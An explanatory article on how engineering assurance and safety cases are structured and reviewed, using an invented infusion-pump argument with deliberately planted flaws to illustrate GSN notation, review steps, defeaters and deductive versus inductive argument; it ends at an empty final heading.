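# Assurance cases: how safety arguments are checked for correctness and comprehensibility

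## What is an assurance case, and what does it mean to check one?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property for a stated use and setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety; other assurance cases concern security, reliability or harm to the environment. Manufacturers and operators prepare assurance cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways, aircraft and medical devices, and regulators read them when deciding whether a system may enter service.

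The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a convincing, well-reasoned argument that a system, service or organisation will work the way it is meant to in a defined application and environment, with a body of evidence behind it. The standard comes from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group, which maintains the most widely used notation for these arguments. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) repeats the definition in a British defence standard, under which the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Under both definitions, a case covers only a specified use and environment. A drug pump that is safe beside a hospital bed may be unsafe in an ambulance, so a case for the first use gives no reason to trust the second.

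Most older safety standards list the evidence developers must produce but don't explain why it is enough. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software without explicitly saying why meeting them is enough. In an assurance case, the developer chooses the evidence and has to argue that it suffices. This suits new kinds of system, for which no proven list exists, but it leaves more work for whoever checks the case. A whole industry examines a shared guideline, whereas a one-off argument may be read only by its authors and one regulator. Rushby favours assurance cases, but his largest concern is how much independent review these one-off arguments receive.

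### Claims, steps and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from Adelard, the company that developed the CAE notation, gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example. The top claim is the one the whole case is meant to support. The author supports it with narrower claims, and those with still narrower ones, until the lowest claims rest on evidence: test results, analyses, proofs, records or expert judgements. An argument step is the inference from one set of lower claims or evidence to the claim directly above. A reader can check even a long case one step at a time by asking whether the lower claims or evidence, if true, are enough to support the claim above.

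An assurance case also states the context and assumptions under which its claims hold. Context specifies what a claim is about, for instance by defining a word or naming where the system will be used. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a diagram, using either Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the early 1990s, or Adelard's Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation.

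| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal: a rectangle | Claim node |
| Inference from lower claims to a higher one | Strategy: a parallelogram | Argument node |
| Evidence | Solution: a circle that holds a reference to the document | Evidence node, likewise a reference |
| Context | Context: a box with rounded ends | Text inside the claim |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Side condition on the argument |
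| Reason for choosing a claim or strategy | Justification: an oval marked "J" | Text in the argument node |

GSN has two kinds of arrow. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim down to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run from a claim or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. CAE arrows point the other way, from support up to claim. In GSN, a context or assumption applies to everything beneath the element it is attached to, whereas a justification applies only to that element. Loops are not allowed because they would let a claim support itself. According to Rushby, CAE users put more emphasis on the written justification of each step, while GSN users put more on the overall structure of the argument.

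The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. Both notations also let an author connect a claim to its support without writing down the inference between them. Adelard permits this where the approach is straightforward or the intended audience knows it well, but Rushby warns that different readers may then supply different inferences.

Context elements carry a similar risk. Rushby reports an analysis by Patrick Graydon of NASA, who found three possible readings of a context element labelled "control system definition". It might be an assertion that the system in operation matches the definition, additional information, or merely an explanation of a term. If the author intends only to explain a term but the regulator reads the element as an assertion about the real system, the regulator will believe that somebody has vouched for a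 claim that nobody checked.

### A constructed example: the infusion pump

An infusion pump pumps fluids into a patient in a controlled manner, according to *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014). This document is guidance for pump makers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Over-infusion is among the problems that users most often report to the FDA.

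The argument below is an invented example in GSN. Its test results are also invented, but its three hazards come from the tables of hazards and causes that the FDA supplies to manufacturers.

| Label | Kind | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Claim | The pump does not deliver too much drug to the patient. | (top claim) |
| C1 | Context | The setting is an adult hospital ward with trained nurses. The pump runs software release 3.2. "Too much" means a rate above the maximum that the hospital has set for the drug. | G1 |
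| A1 | Assumption | Each bag holds the drug at the concentration printed on its label. | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argument over each hazard in the manufacturer's hazard list | G1 |
| G2 | Claim | A nurse who enters a wrong rate cannot start an infusion above the maximum. | S1 |
| G3 | Claim | Uncontrolled flow from the bag does not exceed the maximum. | S1 |
| G4 | Claim | A software fault does not drive the pump above the maximum. | S1 |
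| Sn1 | Evidence | Report of a user test with 30 nurses, software release 3.2 | G2 |
| Sn2 | Evidence | Report of a bench test of uncontrolled flow, 100 trials | G3 |
| Sn2 | Evidence | Report of a fault-injection test, software release 3.1, 500 faults | G4 |

The manufacturer concludes that G1 is true because it has dealt with the three hazards. First, a nurse may press the wrong key or strike a key twice, so the pump compares every rate with the hospital's maximum before it starts. In the user test, nurses entered 200 rates above the maximum, some by accident and some on instruction, and the pump refused them all. Second, gravity can make the drug flow into the patient without the motor if a valve breaks, if damage lets air into the line, or if the pump stands far above the patient. The bench test reproduced all three conditions, and the flow stayed below the maximum in every trial. Third,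 a software error could corrupt the command that sets the rate. Test engineers introduced 500 such errors, and an independent circuit stopped the motor each time.

### Where the practice came from

Rushby traces the safety case to British industry. The nuclear sector began using safety cases for plant design in the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation required them from 1965. In 1972, a government committee under Lord Robens set out the general principle. It argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open, with controls in proportion to the risk.

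Three accidents led regulators to apply this principle to other industries. In 1974 an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive drafted regulations that in effect required safety cases. Before they took effect, a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin, and the European Community issued a directive, modelled on the British work, that required a "safety report" from hazardous sites. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and within a decade of their adoption reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from the effect of other changes companies made after the disaster.

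Early safety cases were narratives. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for some functions, including emergency shutdown. The engineers working on the safety case found no good way to fit computer systems into it, so they required an explicit argument linking the evidence to the goals. During the 1990s researchers gave that argument its present hierarchical form, some of them drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people argue in practice. The broader term "assurance case" followed when engineers applied the same structure to security and other properties.

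### Who writes, reviews and accepts a case

The organisation that builds or operates the system writes the case. According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), which follows the safety engineer Tim Kelly, the developer prepares the case and reviews it internally, then a certification authority accepts it if it contains no major flaw in reasoning or weakness in evidence. Many cases also pass through an independent assessor. Rushby counts independent assurance that the evidence is sufficient among the usual contents of a safety case. A reviewer is anyone who does this checking, whether at the developer, at the regulator or elsewhere.

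Internal review can be a demanding test, because the people who know the system best are often the hardest to convince. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises developers to choose reviewers who were not closely involved in the writing, or who can imagine themselves as the person responsible for acceptance. It also advises involving the accepting authority early. Authorities seldom approve interim conclusions, so at that stage developers can realistically aim only to avoid serious objections.

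The FDA recommends, but does not require, that infusion pump manufacturers include a safety case in their applications to market a device in the United States. FDA staff review the safety case and compare its arguments with data on devices already in use.

Real cases have far more than the ten elements above. One for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, according to Yu and colleagues. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore distinguishes the safety case, which brings together all of a project's safety information, from the Safety Case Report, which summarises its arguments and contains only what its author selected.

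### Four questions a check can ask

"The case passed review" can mean any of four things.

To check whether the conclusion follows, the reviewer supposes that every lower claim is true and asks whether the higher claim would then be true as well. For the pump, the reviewer asks whether G2, G3 and G4 together are enough for G1. This check doesn't require reading the test reports. Experts disagree about how strict the standard should be. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group treats these arguments as generally inductive, meaning the premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. Rushby wants each step from claims to a higher claim to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

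*Is the evidence good?* The reviewer answers this by reading the documents cited as evidence, because even flawless reasoning can't establish a claim if it relies on a test that nobody carried out. If an author claims that the hazard log shows every hazard as closed, the reviewer checks the log. Each document must exist and support the claim it is cited for, and competent people or suitable tools must have produced it.

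Comprehensibility depends on who is reading an assurance case and how long they have, so a correct argument can still be hard to understand. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, whom Rushby quotes, found in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference every industrial safety case they studied before they could extract its argument, which often turned out to be convincing. A tidy diagram can also make a bad inference easy to follow.

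*Is the risk it leaves acceptable?* No assurance case shows that harm is impossible, and a reviewer may agree with every line and still object to the level of risk. In a control-system example that the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group uses, one claim is that the probability of a hazard is below one in a million per year, and another is that the probability of a different hazard is below one in a thousand. The diagram includes the targets for tolerable risk as context, which means the argument takes them as given. It is for regulators, legislators and the people exposed to judge whether one in a thousand is rare enough. US civil aviation rules require failures with worse consequences to be rarer, and catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is expected during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. In the pump example, a doctor could accept the whole argument for G1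 and still think the hospital's maximum rates are too high for frail patients.

### How an audit report differs

An audit report is an outside party's written conclusion on whether stated claims or practices meet stated criteria, and the auditor is free to report that they do not. In a safety case, the developer argues for a top claim that it chose and wants the reader to accept. A reviewer of a safety case therefore looks hard for whatever the developer had reason to leave out.

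An audit's criteria can be much narrower than safety. An auditor might examine the pump maker's records and correctly conclude that its engineers followed the company's test procedure on every occasion sampled. The pump could still be dangerous if the procedure was poor. A developer can cite an audit report as evidence in a safety case, and an auditor can examine a safety case. A reader can ask the same four questions about an audit report, but also needs to know who chose the criteria, what the auditor had access to and who paid for the work.

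## How does a reviewer work through an assurance case and look for flaws?

A reviewer has to find an argument before judging it, and SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) reports that people who regularly review and accept assurance cases name this as a key difficulty. An author may scatter the claims over several chapters, put the evidence in appendices and leave the reader to guess the reasoning. SCSC calls the work of recovering the argument "industrial archaeology". It can take up whole rounds of comments on presentation before anyone assesses the quality of the argument. Authors also tend to know the system better than the reviewer does, so they skip steps of reasoning that seem obvious to them and use acronyms the reviewer doesn't know.

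SCSC's answer is a review in four steps, which it took from Tim Kelly.

### Kelly's four steps

1. Argument comprehension. The reviewer identifies the main claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. With a GSN diagram this should take little effort, and consists largely of checking that the author used each shape for its proper purpose.
2. Well-formedness. The reviewer looks for errors of structure, such as circular arguments, claims with nothing beneath them, evidence with no clear role and fragments that connect to nothing else. Software can do part of this.
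3. Expressive sufficiency. The reviewer asks whether the author has written down enough for a reader to understand each inference, and may demand a definition or an explicit strategy before going further.
4. Criticism and defeat. The reviewer asks whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough to support the conclusion, and looks for facts that would overturn it.

Each step depends on the one before. A reviewer must identify the argument before checking its connections, and an argument may look weak in step 4 only because the author left out an explanation that the reviewer would have asked for in step 3. SCSC therefore advises reviewers to stop when a problem at one step is likely to undermine the later ones. This also saves experts' time, since criticizing an argument takes far more thought and knowledge of the system than checking it for missing links.

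Some common errors show what the early steps are for. A strategy should describe a way of arguing, but an author may hide a claim in one by writing "Interlocks used". Because the claim is not in a claim box, nothing beneath it has to support it. Another author may attach a fault tree, an analysis of how failures combine, as context for a claim about failure rates. The fault tree is evidence, and a reviewer should examine it as evidence. SCSC also warns of "leaps of faith". In its example, the only support for the claim that an industrial press is acceptably safe is the statement that a cage surrounds the belts. The reader also needs the intermediate claims that the author is dealing with each operating hazard in turn and that the cage keeps hands out of the machinery.

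### The infusion pump, step by step

The invented infusion-pump argument contains three deliberate flaws, but a reviewer finds none of them when checking whether the argument is comprehensible. The top claim, G1, and the three hazard claims beneath it are easy to find, and each hazard claim cites one report. The strategy, S1, describes a way of arguing and contains no hidden claim.

The check for well-formedness shows that the bench test of uncontrolled flow and the fault-injection test are both labelled Sn2. A reviewer who signs off "Sn2" may therefore have read only one of the two reports. The rest of the structure is well formed, with no loops and with evidence for every lowest-level claim.

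When checking for expressive sufficiency, the reviewer finds a missing definition. Strategy S1 argues over each hazard in "the manufacturer's hazard list", but no context element identifies that list. A reader can see three hazards but can't tell whether the list contains more. SCSC's press example has a similar strategy, over "all identified operating hazards", but includes a context element that points to the list.

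The remaining flaw appears only in step 4. Context C1 limits the argument to software release 3.2, but the test engineers injected their 500 faults into release 3.1. The programmers may have changed the code that sets the rate between the two releases. The manufacturer could repeat the test on release 3.2 or argue that the changes do not affect the behaviour under test. Until it does, G4, the claim about software faults, lacks support for the pump that the hospital would use, and so does G1.

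A reviewer who had started with criticism would soon have asked whether three hazards are enough. Without the list, that question has no answer.

### Judging a single argument step

SCSC names six attributes that determine whether premises are sufficient for a conclusion. The pump raises a question under each.

| Attribute | What the reviewer asks | In the pump argument |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the support extend to the whole conclusion? | Are wrong entries, uncontrolled flow and software faults the only causes of over-infusion? |
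| Dependency | Do separate strands of support share a weakness? | Do the rate check and the circuit that stops the motor rely on the same stored maximum? |
| Definition | Has the author drawn the argument too narrowly or too loosely? | "Too much" means too high a rate. Could a permitted rate, kept up for too long, still deliver an overdose? |
| Directness | Does the support address the conclusion itself? | Records of good programming practice would support G4 only indirectly. |
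| Relevance | Does the evidence concern this claim about this system? | Does a test of release 3.1 support a claim about release 3.2? |
| Robustness | Would the conclusion survive a change in the evidence? | Did the flow stay far below the maximum in the bench test, or only just below it? |

The question about definition may matter most to a patient, although it is not one of the planted flaws. The author has defined "much" so that G1 can be true while someone receives a dangerous total dose. Assessing robustness also takes more judgement than comparing margins. SCSC points out that a system that barely meets its target under pessimistic assumptions may be more convincing than one that meets it comfortably under optimistic ones. Reviewers should name the attribute when they object, because an author can act more easily on "lack of coverage" than on "insufficient argument".

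Asking such questions of every step is slow. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and averaged 16 years' experience in assurance. All 19 used some kind of review, but only five described going through the argument step by step to see whether the lower claims support the one above, which the researchers call interrogation. They usually contrasted it with reviews of spelling, notation or style. One participant remarked that checking every decomposition in a GSN case becomes labour-intensive, and a case of industrial size can have around 500 nodes.

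The same participant was uneasy about how much the profession trusts peer review. That unease is reasonable if "review" can mean either checking for typing errors or examining every inference. The figure of five is tentative, because the researchers recruited people from their own professional networks and counted the methods that came up in conversation. Other participants may also interrogate arguments without having mentioned it.

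Holloway and Wasson's iTest, which Diemert and colleagues describe, is a published method for questioning an argument. The reviewer takes one step at a time and asks whether its syntax is proper, whether its premises are acceptable, whether its reasoning is acceptable, and whether accepting the conclusion is justified. Asking about premises and reasoning separately keeps the reviewer from excusing a bad inference because its premises are true.

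A reviewer can do all of this without opening the test reports, so SCSC adds a further step of auditing the cited documents. The reviewer also has to decide how far to trust each document, and mistakes in one part of a report reduce confidence in the rest. SCSC compares this with the law, where a court may exclude forensic evidence or give it less weight if nobody can vouch for how it was collected and analysed.

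### Criteria for the whole case

Kelly gives the reviewer steps to follow, while Chowdhury's doctoral thesis, *Assurance Case Templates* (2021), lists twelve criteria for evaluating a case. Five concern structure: syntax, traceability, robustness, understandability and efficiency. Seven concern content: a convincing basis for the case, the rigour of the argument, the quality of the hazard analysis, the argument for completeness, the handling of repeated arguments, ALARP and confidence. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is a British principle that an operator must keep reducing a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth.

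Much of the list overlaps with Kelly's procedure. Checking syntax is part of Kelly's well-formedness step, and judging rigour and completeness is part of the criticism step. The ALARP criterion adds the question of whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which Kelly's steps don't cover. Hazard analysis also has its own criterion, which suits arguments like the pump's that depend entirely on the list of hazards. Confidence is only one of the twelve criteria, since Chowdhury holds that evaluation should do more than measure how sound the reasoning is.

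Chowdhury describes each criterion twice, from the developer's point of view and from an external reviewer's. He wanted to make evaluation less subjective. He applies the criteria to a simple case study, which shows how to use them but cannot establish that two reviewers would reach the same verdict.

Nine of the 19 practitioners in the interview study also used checklists, drawn from standards or their own organisation's experience. They used them more often to check that a case covered the expected topics than to assess formal compliance. A topic checklist would not have revealed the problem with the pump's fault-injection test, because the case does cover that topic.

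A reviewer who follows the developer's diagram branch by branch also accepts how the developer divided up the problem, and may miss a danger that no branch covers. Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, propose that assessors write their own assurance case and use it to examine the one submitted. Their example is the system that triggers a reactor's emergency shutdown, or trip. They worked from design documents that a manufacturer had submitted to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

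The assessor's top claim is that interactions between the protection system and its surroundings will not degrade the trip function. A developer should never use this as the top claim of an application, because a system could satisfy it and still be unsafe. A developer might argue in one branch that the requirements lead to a safe system, and in another that the finished system meets them. The assessor's claim draws on both of these usual branches, so the assessor can use it to test whether they connect.

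Gao and colleagues then narrow the claim to failures in the systems that feed signals to the protection system. They separate design from operation and maintenance, and divide design failures into single random failures, systematic failures that can affect several parts at once, and everything else. For random failures, the assessor checks separately that the engineers identified them, characterised them and dealt with them. For each check, the assessor needs evidence that the method can be trusted and a record of how the engineers applied it.

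Fukushima illustrates why the three checks should be separate. The plant had a seawall to protect against the known tsunami hazard, but the engineers had underestimated the height of the worst possible wave, and waves of 13 to 14 metres arrived. A reviewer who asked only whether the plant had a defence against tsunamis would have been satisfied.

An assessor of the infusion pump might begin with the claim that no single fault can disable both the rate check and the circuit that stops the motor. The rate check supports G2 and the circuit supports G4, so someone who reads those branches separately has no reason to ask which parts the check and the circuit share. Gao and colleagues would also ask the manufacturer to defend its hazard list. A claim to have identified every hazard needs evidence that the method was suitable, the team was qualified and a further search found nothing new. The pump's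 assurance case includes none of this evidence.

An expert assessor confirmed that the top claim reflects what reviewers want to check. Gao and colleagues did not measure whether assessors find more flaws this way, and a second case takes time to write. They suggest that several small cases, each about one concern, may work as well for an assessor as one large case.

### Defeaters

To criticize an assurance case, a reviewer searches for reasons to doubt its argument, which safety engineers call defeaters. This is the hardest part of a review because the decisive fact may be missing from the case. SCSC insists that a good case cannot be selective in what it presents, but only a reviewer with extensive knowledge of the field will notice what the author left out.

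A rebutting defeater supports the opposite of a claim. For example, an incident report that records a certain failure rebuts the claim that this failure has never occurred. An undercutting defeater attacks the link between a claim and its support. In SCSC's example, somebody concludes from a vehicle's speed of 80 miles per hour that the driver is breaking the speed limit. If the road turns out to be private, that conclusion no longer follows, even though the speed is correct.

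For the pump, a hospital's record of a release 3.2 pump running above the maximum would rebut G1. Suppose instead that the test engineers had injected faults only into the main processor and never into the circuit that stops the motor. All 500 results would still be correct, but they would no longer establish that software faults are harmless, which undercuts the step from the test to G4.

An author can answer a rebuttal by disputing the counter-evidence, but if that evidence is good, the claim is false and the author has to change either the claim or the pump. To answer an undercutting defeater, the author may only need to add a further test or a missing premise.

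SCSC advises restraint with undercutting, because a determined critic of an inductive argument can always think of some circumstance in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. SCSC also acknowledges that it uses "rebuttal" and "undercutting" differently in another part of the standard.

### Building confidence by removing doubts

In eliminative argumentation, defeaters become the main material of the argument. The author lists the reasons why a claim might be false and tries to eliminate each one, where a conventional author would collect reasons why it is true. For G4 the list might begin like this:

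- The engineers tested release 3.1, and release 3.2 behaves differently.
- The 500 faults left out some kinds of fault that occur in use.
- One electrical failure can disable both the processor and the circuit that stops the motor.

Repeating the test on release 3.2 would remove the first doubt. The new test can raise other doubts, for instance that the engineers ran it on a prototype, and the author then has to address those too. Confidence in G4 grows as the author rules out ways it could be wrong. Any doubt the author cannot remove stays on the record, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

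The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Gao and colleagues think the way people build assurance cases can encourage this bias. People usually work down from the top claim, although the logic runs up from the evidence. By the time they reach the evidence, they know which claim they need to support and are inclined to find that the available report supports it.

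Twelve of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed had used defeaters and generally found them valuable. One described an organisation that had written a safety case for every release of its product. When its engineers first looked systematically for doubts, they found about 25 problems they had not seen before, about a dozen of which were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and any fresh examination might have found some of the same problems, but it suggests that engineers can write a safety case repeatedly without questioning it.

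The participants also had difficulty knowing when to stop looking for defeaters. Engineers who use failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how parts can fail, have criteria for deciding when they have finished, but no such criteria exist for defeaters. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, describes an ideal in which people are sure they have attended to all doubts and objections, but a reviewer still has to judge when that point has come. Practitioners also disagreed about whether to leave resolved defeaters in the finished case. Resolved defeaters record real problems and their solutions, but readers who do not know the method may take them as signs of a bad system.

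The most serious worry is that easy defeaters inflate confidence. An author can often turn a claim into a defeater by rewording it. For example, "The alarm sounds when the line is blocked" becomes the doubt "unless the alarm fails to sound when the line is blocked", and the same test answers both. A case with fifty resolved doubts of this sort looks more thoroughly examined than one with five, although the author may have learned nothing from them.

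Whether this does harm depends on how much credit a resolved defeater earns, and researchers hold two views. On the deductive view, resolving a doubt returns the argument to where it stood before anyone raised the doubt. On the defeasible view, the author deserves some credit for finding and answering the doubt, and some of its supporters report the number of doubts resolved out of the total, which is not an ordinary probability. Padding gains the author nothing on the deductive view, but that view makes it hard to explain why an argument that has survived serious attack should be more convincing than one that nobody has challenged. The defeasible view explains this, but only if the credit depends on how likely the doubt was to succeed. A bare count gives the same credit for a reworded alarm test as for a doubt about shared wiring.

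### Where to look for defeaters

In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tried to make the search more systematic. They looked through twenty years of literature for published safety arguments with defeaters, added arguments their own team had developed for small drones, and sorted the defeaters into seven categories.

| Category | Source of the doubt | Example about a drone |
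|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Faulty reasoning | The drone has flown successfully before, so all its parts must work. |
| Contextual | Faults, human error or conditions that the case did not assume | Stronger wind than expected drains the battery. |
| Evidence validity | Unreliable or incomplete evidence | The tests of maximum wind speed left out turbulence. |
| Requirements | Missing, wrong, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent requirements | Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system. |
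| Structural | Weakness in the system's design | A short circuit destroys the only transmitter. |
| Adversarial | Deliberate interference | Somebody jams the communications. |
| Uncertainty | Gaps in knowledge, randomness or unforeseen events | Random turbulence prevents the drone from avoiding an obstacle. |

The category of logical fallacies is the most detailed, with 18 types from an earlier list by Greenwell and others. One type is pseudo-precision, as when an author argues that a drone is safe because the forecast is for gusts of 17.9 metres per second and the drone's limit is 18, though no forecast is accurate to a tenth of a metre per second.

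"Structural" in the table refers to the drone's design, not the structure of the argument. A reviewer could use the table as a set of prompts. For the pump, the evidence category would lead the reviewer to the outdated fault-injection test, and the adversarial category would prompt them to ask whether someone could tamper with the stored maximum, which the manufacturer never mentions. The reviewer would still need Kelly's earlier steps, because the taxonomy has no category for clerical errors like the duplicated label.

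The evidence behind the categories is thin, because companies publish so few safety arguments that Gohar and colleagues found only six usable ones, in ten papers. The categories also overlap. For example, unexpectedly strong wind is contextual, while random turbulence counts as uncertainty. The researchers warn that relying on set categories may make people less inventive in looking for new kinds of doubt. They hope the taxonomy will also help language models, which some researchers already use to propose defeaters.

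### Recording why somebody dismissed a doubt

A doubt is of little use to later reviewers if the reasoning about it is lost. A finished case may omit an objection that an engineer raised and a manager dismissed two years earlier. Even if the dismissal was correct then, it may be wrong now because the software or the place where it is used has changed.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording doubts about an assurance case. They reviewed 46 papers on assurance cases and related documentation, and derived 16 criteria for a good record. The card has fields for what the doubt challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developer has responded. It also has a version number, a status such as "open" or "mitigated", and a field for the remaining risk.

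Anyone who rejects a doubt must write the reason in the rationale field. A separate field holds the assumptions on which the assessment rests. For example, a reviewer might object that the 30 nurses in the pump's user test were less tired than nurses on a night shift. The manufacturer might dismiss this doubt because the pump does not accept any rate above the maximum, whoever enters it. The card would also record the assumption that the hospital has stored the correct maximum for each drug. If the hospital later starts updating these limits over a network, an engineer can quickly see which dismissed doubt to reopen.

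One published example concerns a drone flying beyond its pilot's sight. The developers had argued that combining radar, optical sensors and radio signals from other aircraft made hazard detection more reliable. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can make detection less reliable by amplifying the errors they share. The drone took evasive action late in two of eight test flights. The proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too near the sun, but some airframes cannot use it.

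With everything on one page, a reader can also see that the remedy deals with glare but not with the poor calibration blamed in the rationale. The example has a clerical error too, as the affected claim is labelled C3.2 on the card but G1.2 in the accompanying text. Using a form therefore doesn't remove the need for a well-formedness check.

Gohar and colleagues recognise that people could fill in the cards dishonestly or lazily. They call it "defeater hacking" when someone omits, misclassifies or selects defeaters to make a case look stronger than it is. For example, a developer could write careful cards about minor problems and none about major ones. The researchers suggest formal criteria for completeness, automatic searches of logs and failure histories for doubts that people have missed, and third-party assessment. They worked through two examples in detail, the drone and a molecular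 device, and published twelve more cards, but they leave it to future studies to examine how reviewers and developers use the cards in practice.

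## What makes the argument in an assurance case correct?

Engineers disagree about what makes G2, G3 and G4 enough to support G1. Some accept inductive steps, which make the conclusion likely, while others want deductive ones, which guarantee it if the premises are true. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon gives the classic deductive example: all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. He observes that most safety arguments contain looser steps, such as concluding that all hazards are under control because the engineers looked for hazards adequately and dealt with every hazard they found. An accident from a hazard nobody had thought of would show that this conclusion was false, even though both premises were true.

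### Toulmin's model of an inductive step

Stephen Toulmin, whose work influenced both GSN and CAE, set out to describe arguments whose conclusions are not certain. In one of his examples, which Rushby repeats, Peterson is a Swede and hardly any Swedes are Roman Catholics, so Peterson is almost certainly not one. Someone who then sees Peterson take communion at Mass will drop the conclusion, although both premises are still true.

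Toulmin's model has six parts. The table applies them to the pump's claim about software faults.

| Part | Role | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | A software fault does not drive the pump above the maximum. |
| Grounds | The evidence for the claim | An independent circuit stopped the motor after each of 500 injected faults. |
| Warrant | The principle that connects the grounds to the claim | A circuit that stops the motor in so many trials will also stop it on the ward. |
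| Backing | Reasons to trust the warrant | Fault-injection tests correctly predicted how earlier pumps behaved. |
| Qualifier | The strength of the claim | Almost certainly |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the reasoning fails | The programmers have changed the software since the test. |

GSN and CAE have counterparts to the claim, grounds and warrant, but authors who use them seldom write a qualifier. Rushby thinks any case with inductive steps should have a qualifier on every step, because a reader otherwise can't tell whether the premises prove the claim or only suggest it.

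Rushby also objects to Toulmin's model itself. Toulmin was concerned with disputes in fields such as ethics, where the parties may not agree on any premises, and he tied the reasoning closely to its subject. Classical logic separates reasoning from subject. Anyone who accepts "A implies B" and "A" has to accept B, whatever the letters stand for. Rushby thinks engineers have no reason to give up this separation, because their doubts concern the world and not the rules of inference. Experiments offer little guidance. In one study he describes, Adelman and colleagues had people use Toulmin's approach to judge the arguments in two invented magazine articles, but the results were inconclusive and the task was unlike reviewing an assurance case.

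### The case for deductive steps

In Rushby's main argument, an inductive step, where G2, G3 and G4 only suggest G1, lacks a statement that would make them guarantee it. If nobody can imagine such a statement, the step is wrong. An author who knows the statement should add it to the case, but one who doesn't can't say how much doubt its absence creates, so a reviewer can't check the claim that G1 is "probably" true.

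That last inference is too quick, because a manufacturer may know from its records how often its hazard lists have been incomplete, and so know roughly how large the doubt is without being able to name the missing hazard. But the manufacturer could add those records to the case as evidence about the list, and the step above would then no longer need a "probably".

Deductive steps also let a reviewer work on one step at a time. Outside that step, the reviewer only has to check that each claim keeps the same meaning wherever it appears. With an inductive step, the reviewer has to read the other branches to decide whether the gap between the premises and the conclusion is harmless or whether another branch closes it. Authors sometimes surround inductive steps with extra claims to raise confidence, and Rushby knows of no method for deciding when they have added enough.

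One objection, from the philosophy of science, is that no author can be certain of having stated every condition on which a step depends. For example, a metal bar lengthens in proportion to its change in temperature, but not if something rigid encases it or somebody is hammering one end flat, and nobody can list every exception. Rushby concedes that his position is, philosophically, hubris, but defends it on practical grounds. If an author commits to a complete list of conditions, reviewers can try to find a missing one, but they have little to attack if the author says that other conditions may exist.

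Engineers may also find that claims strong enough to guarantee the conclusion are hard to support with evidence. Rushby replies that if nobody can build a good argument for a system, its designers should change the system. This is easier to do with a new pump than with one that hospitals already use.

### How Assurance 2.0 works

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of Adelard, have turned this position into a method they call Natural Language Deductivism. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask authors to make reasoning steps "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". The argument works as an informal proof written in ordinary language, and its premises and conclusion are plausible rather than certain.

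Authors may use only five kinds of step, or "blocks". The examples for the pump are invented.

| Block | What the author does | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a general claim more precise | "Not too much drug" becomes "never above the hospital's maximum rate". |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim over a list, such as components or hazards | One claim about over-infusion becomes three, one for each hazard. |
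| Substitution | Moves from one property or description of the system to another | A result about release 3.1 supports a claim about release 3.2. |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | The flow rate follows from the motor's speed and the volume per turn. |
| Evidence incorporation | Links evidence to a claim about what it records | The report shows that the motor stopped after each of 500 faults. |

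Each step needs a written justification, and most also need a side-claim, which states whatever else must be true for the lower claims to guarantee the higher one. Logically, a side-claim is one more premise, but the author draws it separately so that reviewers notice it. For the pump's concretion step, it might be "An infusion that never exceeds the maximum rate cannot deliver too much drug." The original diagram hid this assumption in context C1's definition of "too much". The assumption is false if a permitted rate continues for too long.

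Authors keep lengthy technical reasoning outside the argument. If engineers have proved mathematically that a program meets its specification, the case includes this as a claim and cites the proof as evidence. Specialists can also write a separate "theory", for instance of what makes a test campaign trustworthy, that several cases can cite.

The rule about deductive steps has exceptions. While a design is still changing, an author can add an unsupported side-claim, "something missing here", which makes the step nominally deductive and reminds everyone that it isn't finished. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) also allows some inductive steps in a finished case, provided the author records the gap as an assumption or a remaining risk.

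### Repairing the pump argument

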